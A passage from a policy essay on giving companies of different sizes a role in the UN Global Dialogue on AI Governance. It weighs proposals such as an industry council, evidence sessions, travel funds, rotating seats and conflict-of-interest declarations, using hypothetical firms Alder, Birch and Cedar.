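Business groups wanted companies to have a larger role in the Dialogue, but they didn't want it to lead to binding rules. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, asked the UN to let industry take part on an equal footing with governments. It opposed negotiated outcomes and any requirement to disclose source code. Respondents to the consultation could choose up to four of seven priorities, and the four CCIA chose didn't include the one on transparency, accountability and human oversight.

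CCIA also said small and medium-sized companies were underrepresented and suggested targeted outreach, separate consultations and case studies to include them. It described these companies mainly as users of AI that would benefit from cheaper tools and free movement of data across borders. Large providers want the same policies, but a small developer like Birch, which competes with them, might ask for different ones.

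*Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026), coordinated by the International Chamber of Commerce, proposed that legal duties fall on whoever can best identify and manage each risk. This principle is sensible and would protect Cedar from having to explain how Birch trained its model. But companies can disagree about who is best placed. Birch could say that only Cedar knows its customers, while Cedar could say that only Birch understands the model. Someone has to assign the duty in advance, or both may leave the safeguards untested.

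Trade groups may also overstate how much companies dislike regulation. The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026) draws on survey answers from 32 private-sector respondents. Their most common view was that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for both their own organisations and the public. The Center acknowledges that the sample is too small to represent business as a whole. People who answer a survey on AI governance may also be unusually interested in the subject.

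Critics thought the Dialogue asked too little of the leading companies. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, praise its reach: more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. But they argue that the discussions rarely identified who was responsible for harms, including frontier companies. They want the Dialogue to set clearer expectations, such as mandatory disclosures, and to help regulators enforce them, since the UN has no power to enforce them itself.

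They also propose regular regional meetings with the authority and money to shape the Dialogue's priorities. These could suit small companies better than one large event. In Nairobi, for example, Cedar could explain its problem with Swahili safeguards to officials who speak the language.

### An industry council or a defined role

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative before the Panel existed, is the most detailed plan for bringing companies into the UN's scientific work. It would keep people with current ties to industry or government off the main expert committee, including consultants who earn significant sums from either, but former employees could join. Each working group of 15 to 20 specialists could include up to three people with industry ties.

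Companies would advise the committee through a separate industry council, and civil society would have a parallel council. The industry council would include large developers, smaller firms, companies that build applications and companies that use AI, chosen with some attention to geography. It would meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts of the annual report. Morse and colleagues think companies may share more if the meetings are regular.

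The council could also add footnotes to the report, but only if every member agreed. Any small company could then block a footnote that served only the large ones, but Alder could also block a footnote recording a small company's disagreement. Signed minority comments would be more informative. The UN chose a single expert panel instead, but it could still add an industry council.

SCSP, an American technology policy group, proposed almost the opposite for a new international forum, in which developers above a certain level of computing power would become full voting members. This would bring in the companies with the most evidence but also let them vote on the rules that apply to them. Cedar would have no vote, and whether Birch had one would depend on where the forum set the threshold.

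Camelli and de Mooij would leave decisions with governments and try to make it easier to contribute. They recommend online consultations, regional workshops, written submissions on set topics and explicit targets for the balance of participants. A small reference group that includes companies would advise on how to run the process.

NYU CIC's first paper on the private sector diagnosed problems and deliberately left solutions to a promised second paper. That paper, *Tech at the Table*, was published in September 2026. It proposes that participation depend on a company's role, that outsiders be able to assess what companies report, and that accountability be part of the structure. The aim is to settle in advance why a company is present, how officials will use what it says and what it must answer for.

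In the example, Alder would attend so that officials could question it about evidence that nobody else has. Birch and Cedar would attend mainly to say how a proposed rule would affect them. Holding separate sessions for evidence and for advice would answer much of the objection about time, because small companies wouldn't take up the hours set aside for questioning frontier developers. It would also keep frontier developers from dominating the discussion of rules merely because they know the most about the models.

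### Costs, seats and conflicts of interest

The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so the Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. That makes it hard to pay for small companies to attend. If Cedar's founder spends a week travelling to New York, the company loses a tenth of its working time that week, on top of the fare. For Alder, one person's absence hardly matters. A travel fund would help. Its money should come from governments or a standard charge on large developers, and UN staff should choose who receives it, because a company that accepted a ticket from Alder might hesitate to criticise Alder.

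Written submissions cost much less, but they are easy to overlook. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs' summary of the first Dialogue has 18 pages. That is about one page for every 83 submissions. Officials could give written submissions more influence by publishing a reply to each main argument and questioning some of the writers by video.

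Rotating council seats would let more companies and regions take part. Rotation would work well for smaller firms, since one application developer can usually replace another without much loss. Rotating out a frontier developer would remove evidence that governments need, so it would be better to require those developers to answer questions every year, whether or not they hold a seat. Staggered two-year terms would keep some experienced members on the council.

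Conflict-of-interest rules matter for companies of every size. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Governing the Machine*, Nur Laiq, who co-wrote *Tech at the Table*, calls for strict rules to prevent "institutional capture" by the technology industry. Chatham House warns that holding the Dialogue alongside the telecommunications agency's summits, which saves money and attracts industry, could give companies too much influence. A small company's conflicts may be harder to see. Cedar depends on Birch's model, and it might also rent its computers at a discount from a large cloud provider. It should declare its main suppliers and investors, and anyone who paid for its trip. Otherwise, officials might count Cedar as an independent voice when it is repeating its supplier's views.

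The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its co-chairs as Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They could introduce separate evidence sessions, published replies and declarations of interest by then, because none of these needs a new institution. A council with rotating seats would take longer. Participants in a Brookings discussion noted that the Dialogue's mandate covers only this one further meeting, while the Scientific Panel's runs for three years, so it would be more practical for the Panel to host the council.
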